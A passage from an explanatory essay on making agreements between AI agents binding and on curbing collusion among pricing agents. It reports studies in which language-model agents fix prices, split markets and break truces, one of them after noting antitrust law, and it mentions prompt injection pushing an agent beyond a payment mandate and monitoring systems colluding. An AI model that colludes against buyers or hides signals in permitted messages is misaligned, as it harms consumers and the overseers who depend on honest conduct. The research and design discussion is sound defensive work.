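In these simulations the fine is deducted automatically from the agent's reward, so no agent can break the contract. Outside a simulation, someone has to notice the breach and collect the money. Escrow handles the collection. Each courier's agent deposits 3 with a third party in the morning. In the evening the third party returns the deposit if the agent contributed, and otherwise gives it to the other firm. An agent can't avoid paying by refusing or by reappearing under a new name, because the money has already left its account. The firms give up the use of the money for a day, and they must trust whoever holds it.

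Detecting the breach is harder. An escrow holder can count the entries each agent adds, but an agent could meet its quota with twenty reports of working lifts. Christoffersen and colleagues show that a contract can work without anyone observing the agents' actions if the result reveals which agent deviated. That may be possible with two couriers and signed entries, but with twelve couriers and unsigned entries, a stale list shows that somebody shirked without showing who.

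### Letting a mediator act

A mediator makes the fine unnecessary by acting on agents' behalf. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe it as a reliable party that acts for agents who ask it to, following a rule fixed in advance, but can't force any agent to use it.

For the couriers, the mediator could take over the updating of the list. Its rule is to contribute for both agents if both delegate, and to copy on behalf of the delegating agent if only one does. One agent's gains are then:

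| Its choice | Other contributes | Other copies | Other delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Delegate | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Delegating never earns an agent less than either alternative, and it earns 3 instead of 1 or 0 when the other agent also delegates. The mediator only has to observe who delegated, without judging anyone's conduct or collecting money. It enforces the bargain by carrying it out, so an agent can't pretend to delegate and then do something else, as Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) point out in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

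That holds only if the mediator controls everything the promise depends on. A courier could delegate the updating and still withhold its drivers' reports. Delegation is easier to secure for a payment, which the mediator can make from an account it controls, than for work that depends on a firm's own staff.

Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that in symmetric games, where every player faces the same choices and payoffs, some mediator can always achieve the highest total gain while giving every agent a reason to delegate. The right rule is harder to find in complicated settings. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator only to maximise the total gain, agents sometimes refused to delegate, either because the mediator served them badly or because they could exploit the agents that had delegated. Adding constraints that protected each agent's own interest addressed the problem.

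### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) describes a way to make promises binding without a fine or a mediator. Each player submits a program to act for it, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Suppose both courier firms submit a program that contributes if the other program is identical to it and copies otherwise. Both programs contribute, and each firm gets 3. If one firm submits anything else, the other's program copies and the first firm gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

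Here each side must be able to observe the other's code. Nobody has to punish a defector, since the response is already in the program, but somebody must guarantee that the displayed code is the code that runs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) shows that if firms can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, the stable outcomes (leaving randomised choices aside) are those of the original game. Both couriers then copy. A firm could make such a swap by displaying one prompt and running another.

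Another weakness of Tennenholtz's program is that it compares text, so one extra space makes two otherwise identical programs defect on each other. Firms that write their software separately would almost never cooperate. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, calls the arrangement fragile and unlikely to occur in practice, and proposes a program that responds to behaviour instead. This program cooperates with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it runs the other program to see how that program would act towards it, and copies that action.

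When two such programs simulate each other, each simulation has a 5% chance of contributing without simulating further, so the chain stops after about 20 levels on average. That answer passes back up the chain until both programs contribute. Against a program that always copies, Oesterheld's program contributes only 5% of the time. The copying firm then earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it could have earned.

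Firms don't need to choose the same design. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, shows that his program also cooperates with programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other side will cooperate. This answers the objection about exact copies, but each side still needs the other's code and the computing time to run it.

The behavior of such programs is also easy to misjudge. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, give examples of programs that one would expect to defect on each other but that cooperate, and the reverse. They left open what happens when a program that defects unless it can prove the other will cooperate meets one that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect. In November 2026 Duclaux and colleagues showed that the first defects and the second cooperates,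 which in the courier example would mean 5 for one firm and 0 for the other.

### Trying the devices on language models

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared contracts and mediators with other ways of encouraging cooperation. It tested six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, on the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which self-interest works against the group. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played three times, for more than 50,000 decisions in all.

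When the game allowed contracts or mediators, each model proposed one, the models voted, and they then played under the winning proposal. The scores below run from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The last column gives the result of a simulation in which models that scored well became more common.

| Device | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| New partners, with their past conduct and that of their past partners | 23% | – |
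| New partners, with only their own past conduct | 32% | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Without a device, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, defected nearly all the time. Repeated play helped because an agent could answer one defection with another. Mediators at first did worse than contracts, largely because GPT-4o and the small Qwen model often failed to delegate even when it was in their interest.

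Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller version of reputation can all support full cooperation. In each case, though, everyone defecting is also stable, so the models still had to find the better outcome. The gap between 23% and 80% suggests that some devices make it much easier to find.

With contracts, individual models' scores varied widely around the average, from 114% for the Gemini model without step-by-step reasoning to 56% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. This fits the worry that a skilled proposer takes most of the gain, although some models also lost points to plain defection.

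These results are good evidence that language models can design and accept useful commitments. They provide little evidence about enforcement, because the software applied every contract perfectly and no agent could hide what it had done. The games also had no outsiders whom the agents' cooperation could harm.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether models can use programs that read each other. They showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden and 84% with every name in the code scrambled. Models made more mistakes on programs that act partly at random, which is a drawback for Oesterheld's program because it does too.

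In a second test, agents running on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs that played against each other, with the same payoffs as the couriers. Over ten stages, each agent could read its opponent's previous program and revise its own. Some agents were told to deceive when it was to their advantage. Only these agents used feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The test used one model and ten runs, so it is weak evidence that open code protects against deception.

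### What a payment mandate binds

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) makes a different kind of promise binding, that an agent will stay within the limits its own user has set. It uses signed records called mandates, which Google describes as "verifiable proof of a user's instructions", according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers what the agent is buying and a linked Payment Mandate covers the payment. A Checkout Mandate can be open or closed, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu, an unofficial guide. Suppose a shop owner wants her agent to buy filters while she is away. She signs an open mandate for up to 500 filters at no more than 6 each, for delivery by 11 December. Her agent finds a supplier and agrees to buy 500 at 5.80 each. A closed mandate then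 records authorisation for that exact purchase, and the Payment Mandate authorises the payment of 2,900.

If a prompt injection makes the agent accept 6.50, the purchase falls outside the open mandate, and a party that compares the two can refuse it. AP2 assigns such checks to the parties in a transaction, and each side can use the mandates as evidence in a dispute. Like the storeroom permissions, a mandate works best with limits that software can check. *Agents of Commerce*, which uses AP2's older names for the mandates, gives the example of running shoes with a maximum price, a size and a colour.

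An open mandate permits the agent to buy but doesn't require it to. The supplier can't use it to demand a sale, and the owner can't use it to make the supplier ship. In the couriers' dilemma, mandates would leave all four payoffs unchanged, since each agent would be acting within its authority when it copied. A mandate stops an agent from spending its principal's money on terms the principal never approved, but unlike a contract between agents, it doesn't create an obligation to someone else.

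Lumar's *AP2* reported in July 2026 that use of the AP2 protocol was limited to early pilots, three months after its donation to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group best known for login standards. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, the standards body for card payments, is also developing a way for merchants, banks and card networks to see what a consumer authorised an agent to do.

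A signed limit can also be a bargaining tool. Suppose the owner would pay 6 for a filter but signs a limit of 5, and her agent shows it to a supplier whose costs are 4. The supplier must take 5 or lose the sale, because the agent cannot pay more. But the supplier may have given its own agent a signed minimum of 5.50. Then there is no sale, although the owner and the supplier would both have preferred a sale at 5.25 to none.

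### The shops sign a contract

The contract that helped the couriers would also help the two shops that divided a city. Under their bargain, each shop sold water filters for 12 in its own half and earned 210 a week, compared with 100 under competition. Such a bargain is normally unstable because one shop could charge slightly less than 12 across the whole city, take all 70 sales and earn nearly 420.

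Suppose the shops' agents sign a contract under which a shop that sells in the other's half pays the other 250. If its rival keeps to the bargain, a shop earns 210 by doing the same and at most 170 by breaking it (420 − 250). If its rival breaks the bargain, a shop collects the 250 by keeping to it but earns only 100 by joining the price war, because the two fines cancel. Keeping to the bargain is better in both cases, just as contributing was for the couriers. Households still lose 340 a week, and they have no veto because they are not parties to the contract.

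Mediators and mutually readable programs can also make promises binding. A mediator could set both shops' prices at 12 and, if one shop stopped delegating, lower the other's price. Alternatively, each shop could use a program that charges 12 only if the other shop's program does the same. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's result that such programs can support any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. That condition applies only to the players, so it doesn't protect anyone else. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation among agents can become collusion, and advise using their research with caution.

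Courts ordinarily refuse to enforce cartel agreements, so human cartels have to hold together by other means, which the next section describes. An escrow service that automatically pays out on any signed contract would enforce cartel agreements too, so agents using it would not need those other means.

Contracts can also make an empty threat credible. Suppose a carrier has agreed to deliver two pallets to a shop on Friday. The carrier will earn 20 from the job, and the shop would lose 80 if the pallets didn't arrive. On Thursday, the carrier's agent threatens to cancel unless the shop pays another 50. The shop's agent can ignore the threat because the carrier would lose its 20 by cancelling, even if the shop didn't sue.

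But suppose the carrier's agent first deposits 30 with an escrow service, which will give the money to a stranger if the carrier delivers without the surcharge. Delivering without the surcharge would then leave the carrier 10 worse off than cancelling, so its threat to cancel is credible. The shop is better off paying 50 than losing 80. Once it pays, the carrier gets its deposit back, so the threat costs the carrier nothing.

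The shop could protect itself with a deposit of 60 that it forfeits if it ever pays a surcharge. Paying would then cost 110, so the shop would refuse. If the carrier knew this in time, it would have no reason to make the threat. But if each agent makes its deposit without knowing of the other's, the carrier cancels, the shop loses 80 and the carrier loses its 20. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* gives the similar example of two countries that leave a dispute to representatives, who may fail to settle on the same peaceful outcome even if they are brilliant strategists.

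### Which promises to enforce

An operator can refuse to enforce some contracts, for example by capping the payments, as Christoffersen and colleagues suggest for the sake of fairness. A cap of 200 would stop the shops' contract from deterring undercutting, because a shop that undercut the other would keep 220, more than the 210 it earns by keeping to the contract. But the cap would also block the 450 that the supplier in an earlier example owed for delivering three days late. And the shops could get around it by signing two contracts for 125 each, unless the operator applied the cap to their total.

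A more promising rule would have the operator enforce only contracts in which payment depends on what the signatories do for one another. This rule would allow the couriers' contract but exclude the shops' contract, which depends on sales to households, and the carrier's deposit, which depends on how the carrier treats a shop that never signed. Software could apply the rule through approved templates, such as payment on delivery, with blanks for the goods, price and date.

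This rule would also exclude ordinary insurance against a third party's failure to deliver and useful route-sharing between rival couriers. The shops could evade it by disguising their bargain as a contract for weekly market reports and having an accomplice declare a shop's report late whenever that shop undercuts the other. They could also use a less careful escrow service. An operator could instead enforce a wider range of contracts, provided a competition regulator can read them. A cartel could then have its fines collected only if it let the regulator see evidence against it. None of the experiments described here tested such rules.

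Refusing to enforce agreements has no effect on programs that condition on each other's code, because they don't need an enforcer. An operator can only limit the information these programs have about each other. In a study of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check one another, Duclaux and colleagues simulated eight small programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. They varied transparency from 0, where a program had no information about its opponent, to 1, where it could identify its opponent exactly. In one setting, programs cooperated only if they assigned at least an 80% probability to facing a program they would cooperate with. At a transparency of 0.47, every stable outcome was mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation became stable and every simulated population reached it.

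The exact threshold is specific to these eight programs and would not carry over to language models. The simulation also models a cartel the same way as two couriers sharing a list, so hiding code from other agents would prevent both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner argue for open code partly because regulators and security teams can inspect it. An operator could keep that benefit by showing the shops' pricing programs to a regulator but not to the other shops.

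## Limiting what competing agents see and say

Cartels that can't enforce their agreements in court hold together because their members expect to deal with each other again. A member that cheats gains once, but the others can punish it in every later round if they notice the cheating.

Suppose two firms bottle spring water at no cost. Each morning, each firm decides how many crates to bring to market, and the price of a crate is 12 − Q, where Q is the total number of crates. If one firm brings 4 crates, the other earns q × (8 − q) by bringing q, which is highest at q = 4. When the firms compete, each therefore brings 4 crates, the price is 4 and each earns 16. If each brought only 3 crates, the price would be 6 and each would earn 18. But a firm that expects the other to bring 3 does best by bringing 4.5. The price is then 4.5, and the firm that brought more earns 20.25 while the other earns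 13.5.

If the firms meet only once, both cheat. The same happens if they know in advance which morning will be the last. Neither firm can later punish the other for cheating on that morning, so both will cheat then, whatever happened earlier. That removes the reason not to cheat on the morning before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier morning, back to the first.

If neither knows when the market will end, each can follow a simple rule: bring 3 crates as long as both always have, and after any breach bring 4 for ever. Economists call this a grim trigger. How well it works depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of 1 earned tomorrow. Keeping to the bargain is worth 18 + 18δ + 18δ² + …, or 18/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth 20.25 today and 16 on every later day, or 20.25 + 16δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to the bargain is at least as good when

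δ ≥ (20.25 − 18) / (20.25 − 16) = 2.25 / 4.25 ≈ 0.53.

The numerator is the 2.25 that a firm gains on the day it cheats, and the denominator is that gain plus the 2 it loses on each later day. So collusion can hold if a firm values tomorrow's profit at 53% or more of today's. The discount factor, δ, also accounts for the chance that the market will close for good. A firm that ignores interest but sees a 40% chance of closure each day has a δ of 0.6, which is still high enough for collusion to hold. Software makes the condition easier to meet, because agents can change their offers every hour and few firms discount profits by half over an hour.

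Passing the threshold makes collusion possible, but competing every morning is still stable. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) cites the folk theorem, under which sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any average payoff. Only experiments can show which outcome a given pricing agent will reach.

### From trial and error to language models

In the best-known early experiment, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had simple learning programs set prices against each other. The programs started with no knowledge of the market and learned by trial and error which prices were profitable. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that they learned to charge more than the competitive price, punish a rival that cut its price, and then return to the high price. But they needed long training, and a competitor could easily exploit them.

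The field evidence from German petrol stations fits this pattern in one important respect. Lee reports that where two stations competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had. If the software had merely predicted demand better, one would expect a lone adopter to gain too.

With language models, pricing agents no longer need to be trained for the task. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. It was told to maximise long-run profit and could not send messages. Prices rose above the competitive level under two versions of the instructions, and rose further under the one that warned against undermining profitability than under the one that mentioned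 that lower prices increase sales.

The agents' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war. To test whether this mattered, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its price again. The price rose by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Concern about price wars therefore affects prices, though one sentence expressing it explains only a small part of why they are high.

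In February 2026, after two years of progress in language models, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and still found prices above the competitive level. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly, and profits were a little under halfway between the two benchmarks.

Agents can also divide a market without sending messages like "You take the north". Lin and colleagues gave two firms two products and let them choose how much of each to make for 50 rounds. Each firm could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm stopped making the product that cost it more and never resumed, although resuming would have raised its profit in the short run. Some of this specialisation saved money, but buyers kept only about 73% of the benefit they would have had under competition. The firms also split the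 market when the costs were 49 and 50, although specialising then saved almost nothing. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) reran this market with newer models and found severe collusion in half of the 90 runs without the enforced rules covered in the next section.

How much AI sellers collude seems to depend heavily on which company made their model. Lee put four sellers in a market and ran each on the cheapest model from one of four companies. When all four used Claude, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring. With Gemini the figure was 72%, with DeepSeek 24%, and with GPT zero. Markets that mixed models were not significantly less collusive on average than markets that used only one. In mixed markets, Gemini usually opened with the highest price, and its rivals profited by charging a few cents less.

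### High prices that nobody planned

Critics doubt that all apparent collusion is strategic. Lee cites Abada and Lambin (2023) and den Boer and colleagues (2022), who showed that simple learning programs can appear to collude because they explore too little. If a program stops trying lower prices too early, it never learns that undercutting is profitable.

More thorough learning often leads to competition. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran seven standard learning algorithms against one another for ten million rounds, in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Prices ended at competitive levels in 20 of the 21 pairings that did not involve an algorithm called UCB. Two copies of UCB kept prices near the maximum.

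Language models can also price badly. In 4 of Lee's 20 runs with Gemini alone, all four sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00, far above the monopoly price of 2.05. Each earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. The GPT agents drifted above the monopoly price in 14 of 20 runs without settling. Buyers overpay in such markets, but sellers lose too, so "collusion" seems the wrong word.

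Responses to price cuts can help distinguish strategy from error. Calvano's programs retaliated, while the language models responded more mildly. In Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 runs, under the instructions that led to the highest prices, a seller's next price was only about 0.10 lower when its rival's price was 1.00 lower. In Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude agents cut their prices after about half of new undercuts in the first 30 rounds, but after only about a fifth in later rounds.

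If one of the spring-water firms expected such a mild response, it would cheat. High prices among these agents may therefore depend partly on fear of a price war that their rivals would rarely start. Buyers pay the same whether or not the threat is real, but the remedy may differ. Weakening retaliation won't help much where there is little of it, and getting agents to try lower prices might help more.

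### Hiding and delaying prices

Where retaliation does sustain collusion, a marketplace can delay the retaliation. If a cheat collects 20.25 for k rounds before the other firm responds, the condition for collusion becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.53. With a δ of 0.9, collusion survives a delay of six rounds but not seven. With a δ of 0.99, it survives a delay of up to 63 rounds. A week's delay may therefore be long enough to prevent collusion between sellers that change prices once a day and trade together only briefly, but much too short for sellers that expect to compete for years.

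Delaying the data would achieve nothing in the spring-water market, because a marketplace can't hide from a seller the price it was paid. A firm that brought 3 crates and received 4.5 for each knows that the total was 7.5, so the other firm must have brought 4.5. Secrecy works better when demand varies unpredictably, because a low price may then reflect weak demand rather than extra supply from the other firm, and a firm that punished every low price would keep disrupting a profitable arrangement.

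Experiments with language models suggest that limiting the information agents have can substantially lower the prices they charge. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) found that two patient agents charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the markup fell to 7%.

Bichler and colleagues separated the effects of several design choices, starting with two agents that saw a full list of past prices, including the rival's, and charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup over the competitive level. Replacing the list with a summary, while leaving the rival's price visible, had about the same effect. Making both changes reduced the markup further. When the agents could also revise their pricing only every 50 rounds and assigned probabilities to a set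 of prices, 13% of the markup remained. Shortening the list without summarising it didn't help.

With full lists and visible prices, the agents discussed the rival in 96% to 99% of their notes. With summaries and hidden prices, they did so in only 3% to 6%, and wrote instead about which of their own prices had sold. Each version had only five runs, and results within a version varied widely, so "halved" is a rough estimate.

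Hiding rivals' prices also failed to prevent high prices in some cases. Bichler and colleagues matched an agent that saw everything with one that saw only summaries. When rival prices were visible, both agents ended near the maximum price of 0.36. When the second agent couldn't see its rival's price, it inferred from its own sales that high prices still worked. It raised and lowered its price along with the first agent, and the market price averaged 0.26, compared with a cost of 0.10. These were single runs, but they show that an agent can learn about its rival from its own customers.

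Visible prices can even encourage competition. Among the standard algorithms, pairs that used the rival's price settled at competitive levels within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that did not use it typically needed about 600,000. Hiding rivals' prices from the first group would have kept prices high for longer.

Bichler and colleagues suggest that marketplaces should give sellers' agents delayed, averaged or summarised data instead of rivals' full price histories. But a marketplace controls only the data it supplies. Online prices are usually public, and a seller that profits from collusion has no reason to stop its agent from collecting them. Showing prices only to buyers wouldn't help much if a rival's agent could pose as a buyer, and it would make comparison shopping harder.

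### Sealed bids and new partners

An auction lets the organiser decide more precisely what bidders see and when. Suppose a shop puts a delivery contract out to two carriers, each of which would spend 60 on the job. The carriers have agreed that the first will win with a bid of 100. In an open auction, if the second carrier bids 99, the first sees it and bids 98, and they may keep undercutting each other down to 60, so the second gains nothing by cheating. If both must submit one sealed bid at the same time, the second can bid 99, win the contract and earn 39 before the first can respond. Idowu and colleagues cite the economist Paul Klemperer (2002) on this weakness of open auctions and note that competition specialists often recommend sealed bids.

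But if the carriers bid for a new contract every week and the shop publishes each result, the loser can retaliate a week later. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid secretly, over many rounds, for an item worth the same to both. After each round, both agents learned whether they had won and what bid would have been enough. Agents whose instructions mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value each, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6%. Two bidders that colluded perfectly would have earned nearly 50% each, so sealed bidding prevented most of the possible damage in this small test.

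Another option is to change which firms are paired. Suppose a marketplace pairs each spring-water firm with a random partner every morning, and firms punish only those that cheated them. With m possible partners, a firm that cheats meets the same victim again on average one morning in m. If δ is 0.9, it gains 2.25 today and can expect to lose 18/m in later rounds, so collusion can survive with at most eight possible partners.

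Many industries don't have nine suppliers. The calculation also assumes that firms don't hear how others behaved, so a public list of past winners and prices would undo much of the benefit. In the *CoopEval* tests described earlier, language models cooperated much less when they met new partners, even with access to records of past conduct. A shop might therefore invite a different selection of carriers to bid each week, though it would then never get to know a good one.

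### Prices that nobody can buy at

Sellers can coordinate through public announcements as well as private messages. The European Commission examined container shipping companies that it believed were signalling price increases to one another by announcing them publicly. Idowu and colleagues recount that the Commission ended the practice in 2016 without a fine, requiring the companies to stop publishing non-binding statements of future price intentions.

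Such announcements help a cartel because they let a firm test a price increase with little risk. Suppose a shipping company announces that it will charge 200 more per container next month. If its rivals announce similar increases, it goes ahead, and if they don't, it can withdraw the announcement without losing a customer. Without announcements, it has to raise its actual price first and lose business while it waits to see who follows. The remedy restored this risk and left current prices visible to customers. Losing the early notice may have hurt some customers, since a firm planning next month's shipments would like to know what they will cost.

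A marketplace for agents could build this remedy into its message schema. Rivals' agents could post a price only if a buyer could accept it immediately, and the schema would have no field for planned prices or comments.

Recent tests strongly suggest that competing models will collude if they can communicate. In a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), they began to coordinate prices once they learned they would share a busy street. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs. Opus 5 also recognised at one point that price-fixing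 could violate US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes.

Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes a simulated auction in which agents using 2025 models agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning profitable trades.

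None of these accounts compares the same market with and without messages, so we can't tell how much the channel raised prices. The broken truces suggest that a cartel held together only by talk is weak. Still, a schema without free text would have blocked the proposals, and it would hardly hinder honest sellers of vending-machine snacks.

Competing agents can collude tacitly through prices alone, because a price offered to buyers also informs rivals. The agents in Fish, Lin and Lee's work had no other way to communicate. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language model competed against a simple program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every failure to sell. From the third round on, the model matched the program's price exactly, so both kept selling, and by round 21 both had reached the maximum price. Agents may also hide information inside permitted messages.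 A narrow schema reduces this risk but can't eliminate it.

### Letting a newcomer in

Suppose a third firm with a free spring enters the market and doesn't know about the bargain. The two colluding firms bring 6 crates between them, so the newcomer earns the most by bringing 3. The price falls from 6 to 3, and each of the original firms earns 9 instead of 18. Each would also earn 9 if all three competed, so the first two no longer gain anything by holding back.

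The newcomer might join the bargain instead. With more members, each gets a smaller share of the collusive profit and gains more by cheating, so the members must be more patient to keep colluding. The table shows how this patience threshold changes in the spring-water market as the number of firms grows, next to the prices that Keppo and colleagues observed among patient language-model agents in a different simulated market.

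| Sellers | Lowest δ at which collusion can hold | Observed price above the competitive level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 11% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 3% |

The thresholds rise slowly, and observed prices rose at first. The drop with four and five sellers is much larger than one would expect from these thresholds alone, perhaps because a larger group takes longer to settle on a price. The drop doesn't always occur. In single runs by Bichler and colleagues, three identical agents kept prices well above the competitive level, and four reached the maximum price and stayed there.

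Adding a seller that doesn't imitate the others may reduce collusion more than warning the agents that they are monitored. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two DeepSeek agents charged an average of 1.73, above the competitive price of 1.47. Telling them that the market was monitored lowered the average to 1.58. Adding a third seller, which chose random prices around 1.47, lowered it to about 1.33. Some of this drop came from simply having more sellers, which also lowered the competitive price for the two agents to 1.38. The third seller also couldn't collude, because it ignored what the others did. Garra ran each version only seven times.

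A new competitor has broken coordination in a real market too. Idowu and colleagues describe how three French mobile operators had avoided offering low-cost brands. After a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered in 2012, all three launched such brands to protect their market share. An online marketplace can admit a new seller's agent far more easily than a government can create a new mobile network. But the deposits and verified identities discussed earlier, which keep out cheats, also make entry more expensive.

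### Couriers in the dark

Delayed information can break useful cooperation just as easily. Each of the courier firms with the shared list of loading docks gained 3 if both contributed, 5 if it copied while the other contributed, and 1 if both copied. By the same formula, repetition alone can sustain their cooperation if δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, almost the same threshold as for the spring-water firms. With a δ of 0.9, the seven-round delay that ends the water cartel also ends the couriers' cooperation.

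The couriers, however, don't have to rely on watching each other, because an escrow service or a mediator could properly enforce their bargain. If honest firms can get their agreements enforced and cartels can't, hiding information harms cartels more. That depends on the operator telling the two kinds of agreement apart, which was already the difficulty with contracts.

Hiding prices in a marketplace also hides them from outsiders. Public bodies publish bids partly to expose corruption, though Idowu and colleagues acknowledge that the same openness helps cartels check on their members. Bichler and colleagues argue that regulators need the price of each transaction over time, not just averages, because the same average can come from a steady high price or from sellers undercutting one another in turn. Reading the agents' reasoning can't replace this price data. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful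 yet Collusive*, tested nine language models and found that even the one whose stated reasoning matched its behaviour most closely in structure kept prices above the competitive level.

A marketplace can give sellers a delayed summary and send an auditor the full record immediately. It would be unwise to let a marketplace that takes a percentage of sales be its own auditor, because it can earn more when sellers collude. In the spring-water market, total revenue is 32 a day under competition (8 crates at 4) and 36 under collusion (6 crates at 6).

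## Published rules with enforced penalties

An auditor who can see every sale still needs rules to apply. The rules should be public, so that developers know in advance what their agents may do, and somebody has to make breaking them unprofitable. Computer scientists started with the rules and at first assumed that every agent would obey them.

### Traffic laws for robots

In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) had in mind a Stanford University project to fill a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could control them all, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed giving all the programmers a few rules in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path, and called these rules social laws.

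The main example is a grid with n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one square at a time, and two robots collide if they occupy the same square. If the robots can't sense one another, Traffic Law 1 requires them all to keep moving along a single closed route that snakes through every square. They never collide, but a robot has to travel almost the whole route to reach the square just behind it, which takes almost a million steps on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid.

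Traffic Law 2 is for robots that can detect others one square away. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. At a junction, the robot that arrives first goes first. Inside the blocks between the streets, robots follow a prescribed pattern of moves and waits that keeps earlier arrivals ahead of later ones. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t time units on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n, so a trip of 1,000 units on the large grid takes at most about 3,000. Each robot still decides where to go and in what order.

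A law that forbade all movement would prevent collisions, so Shoham and Tennenholtz needed a test for whether a law is useful. The designer lists the states an agent may need to reach, such as being at the loading dock or at the charger. A law is useful if, for any two of these states, it permits a plan that is certain to take an agent from one to the other, whatever the other law-abiding agents do. Each extra prohibition makes the other agents more predictable but leaves each agent fewer options for its own plans.

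Finding a useful law can be hard because prohibitions interact. A robot may be able to cross a junction eastwards safely only if the law forbids crossing it northwards, while another trip depends on the northward crossing. With 30 possible prohibitions, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that a proposed law is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem becomes manageable if an agent's state consists of a few separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. The designer also has to solve it only once, before the robots start. When several laws would be useful, *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) considers choosing between them by minimality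 and simplicity.

Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what happens if some agents disobey. Most programmers would gladly obey a traffic law, since a collision would damage their own robot too. But a law requiring each of the two spring-water firms to bring 4 crates to market would have to be enforced, because it would cost each firm 2 a day compared with colluding.

### Software that runs an auction house

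An electronic institution is software through which agents must interact. Its designer sets the roles agents can play, such as buyer and seller, and the messages each role may send at each stage. These rules are separate from the agents, so the institution can admit agents built by anyone in any programming language.

*AMELI* (Esteva, Rosell and colleagues, 2004) describes a general system for running such institutions. Each agent communicates only with its own "governor", a program that relays its messages. When a buyer's agent bids, the governor sends the bid to a manager program, which checks it against the rules and the auction so far. If the bid is valid, the manager passes it to the other agents' governors. In one example, a buyer bids for 0 units at €18 each. The manager rejects the bid, so no other agent receives it.

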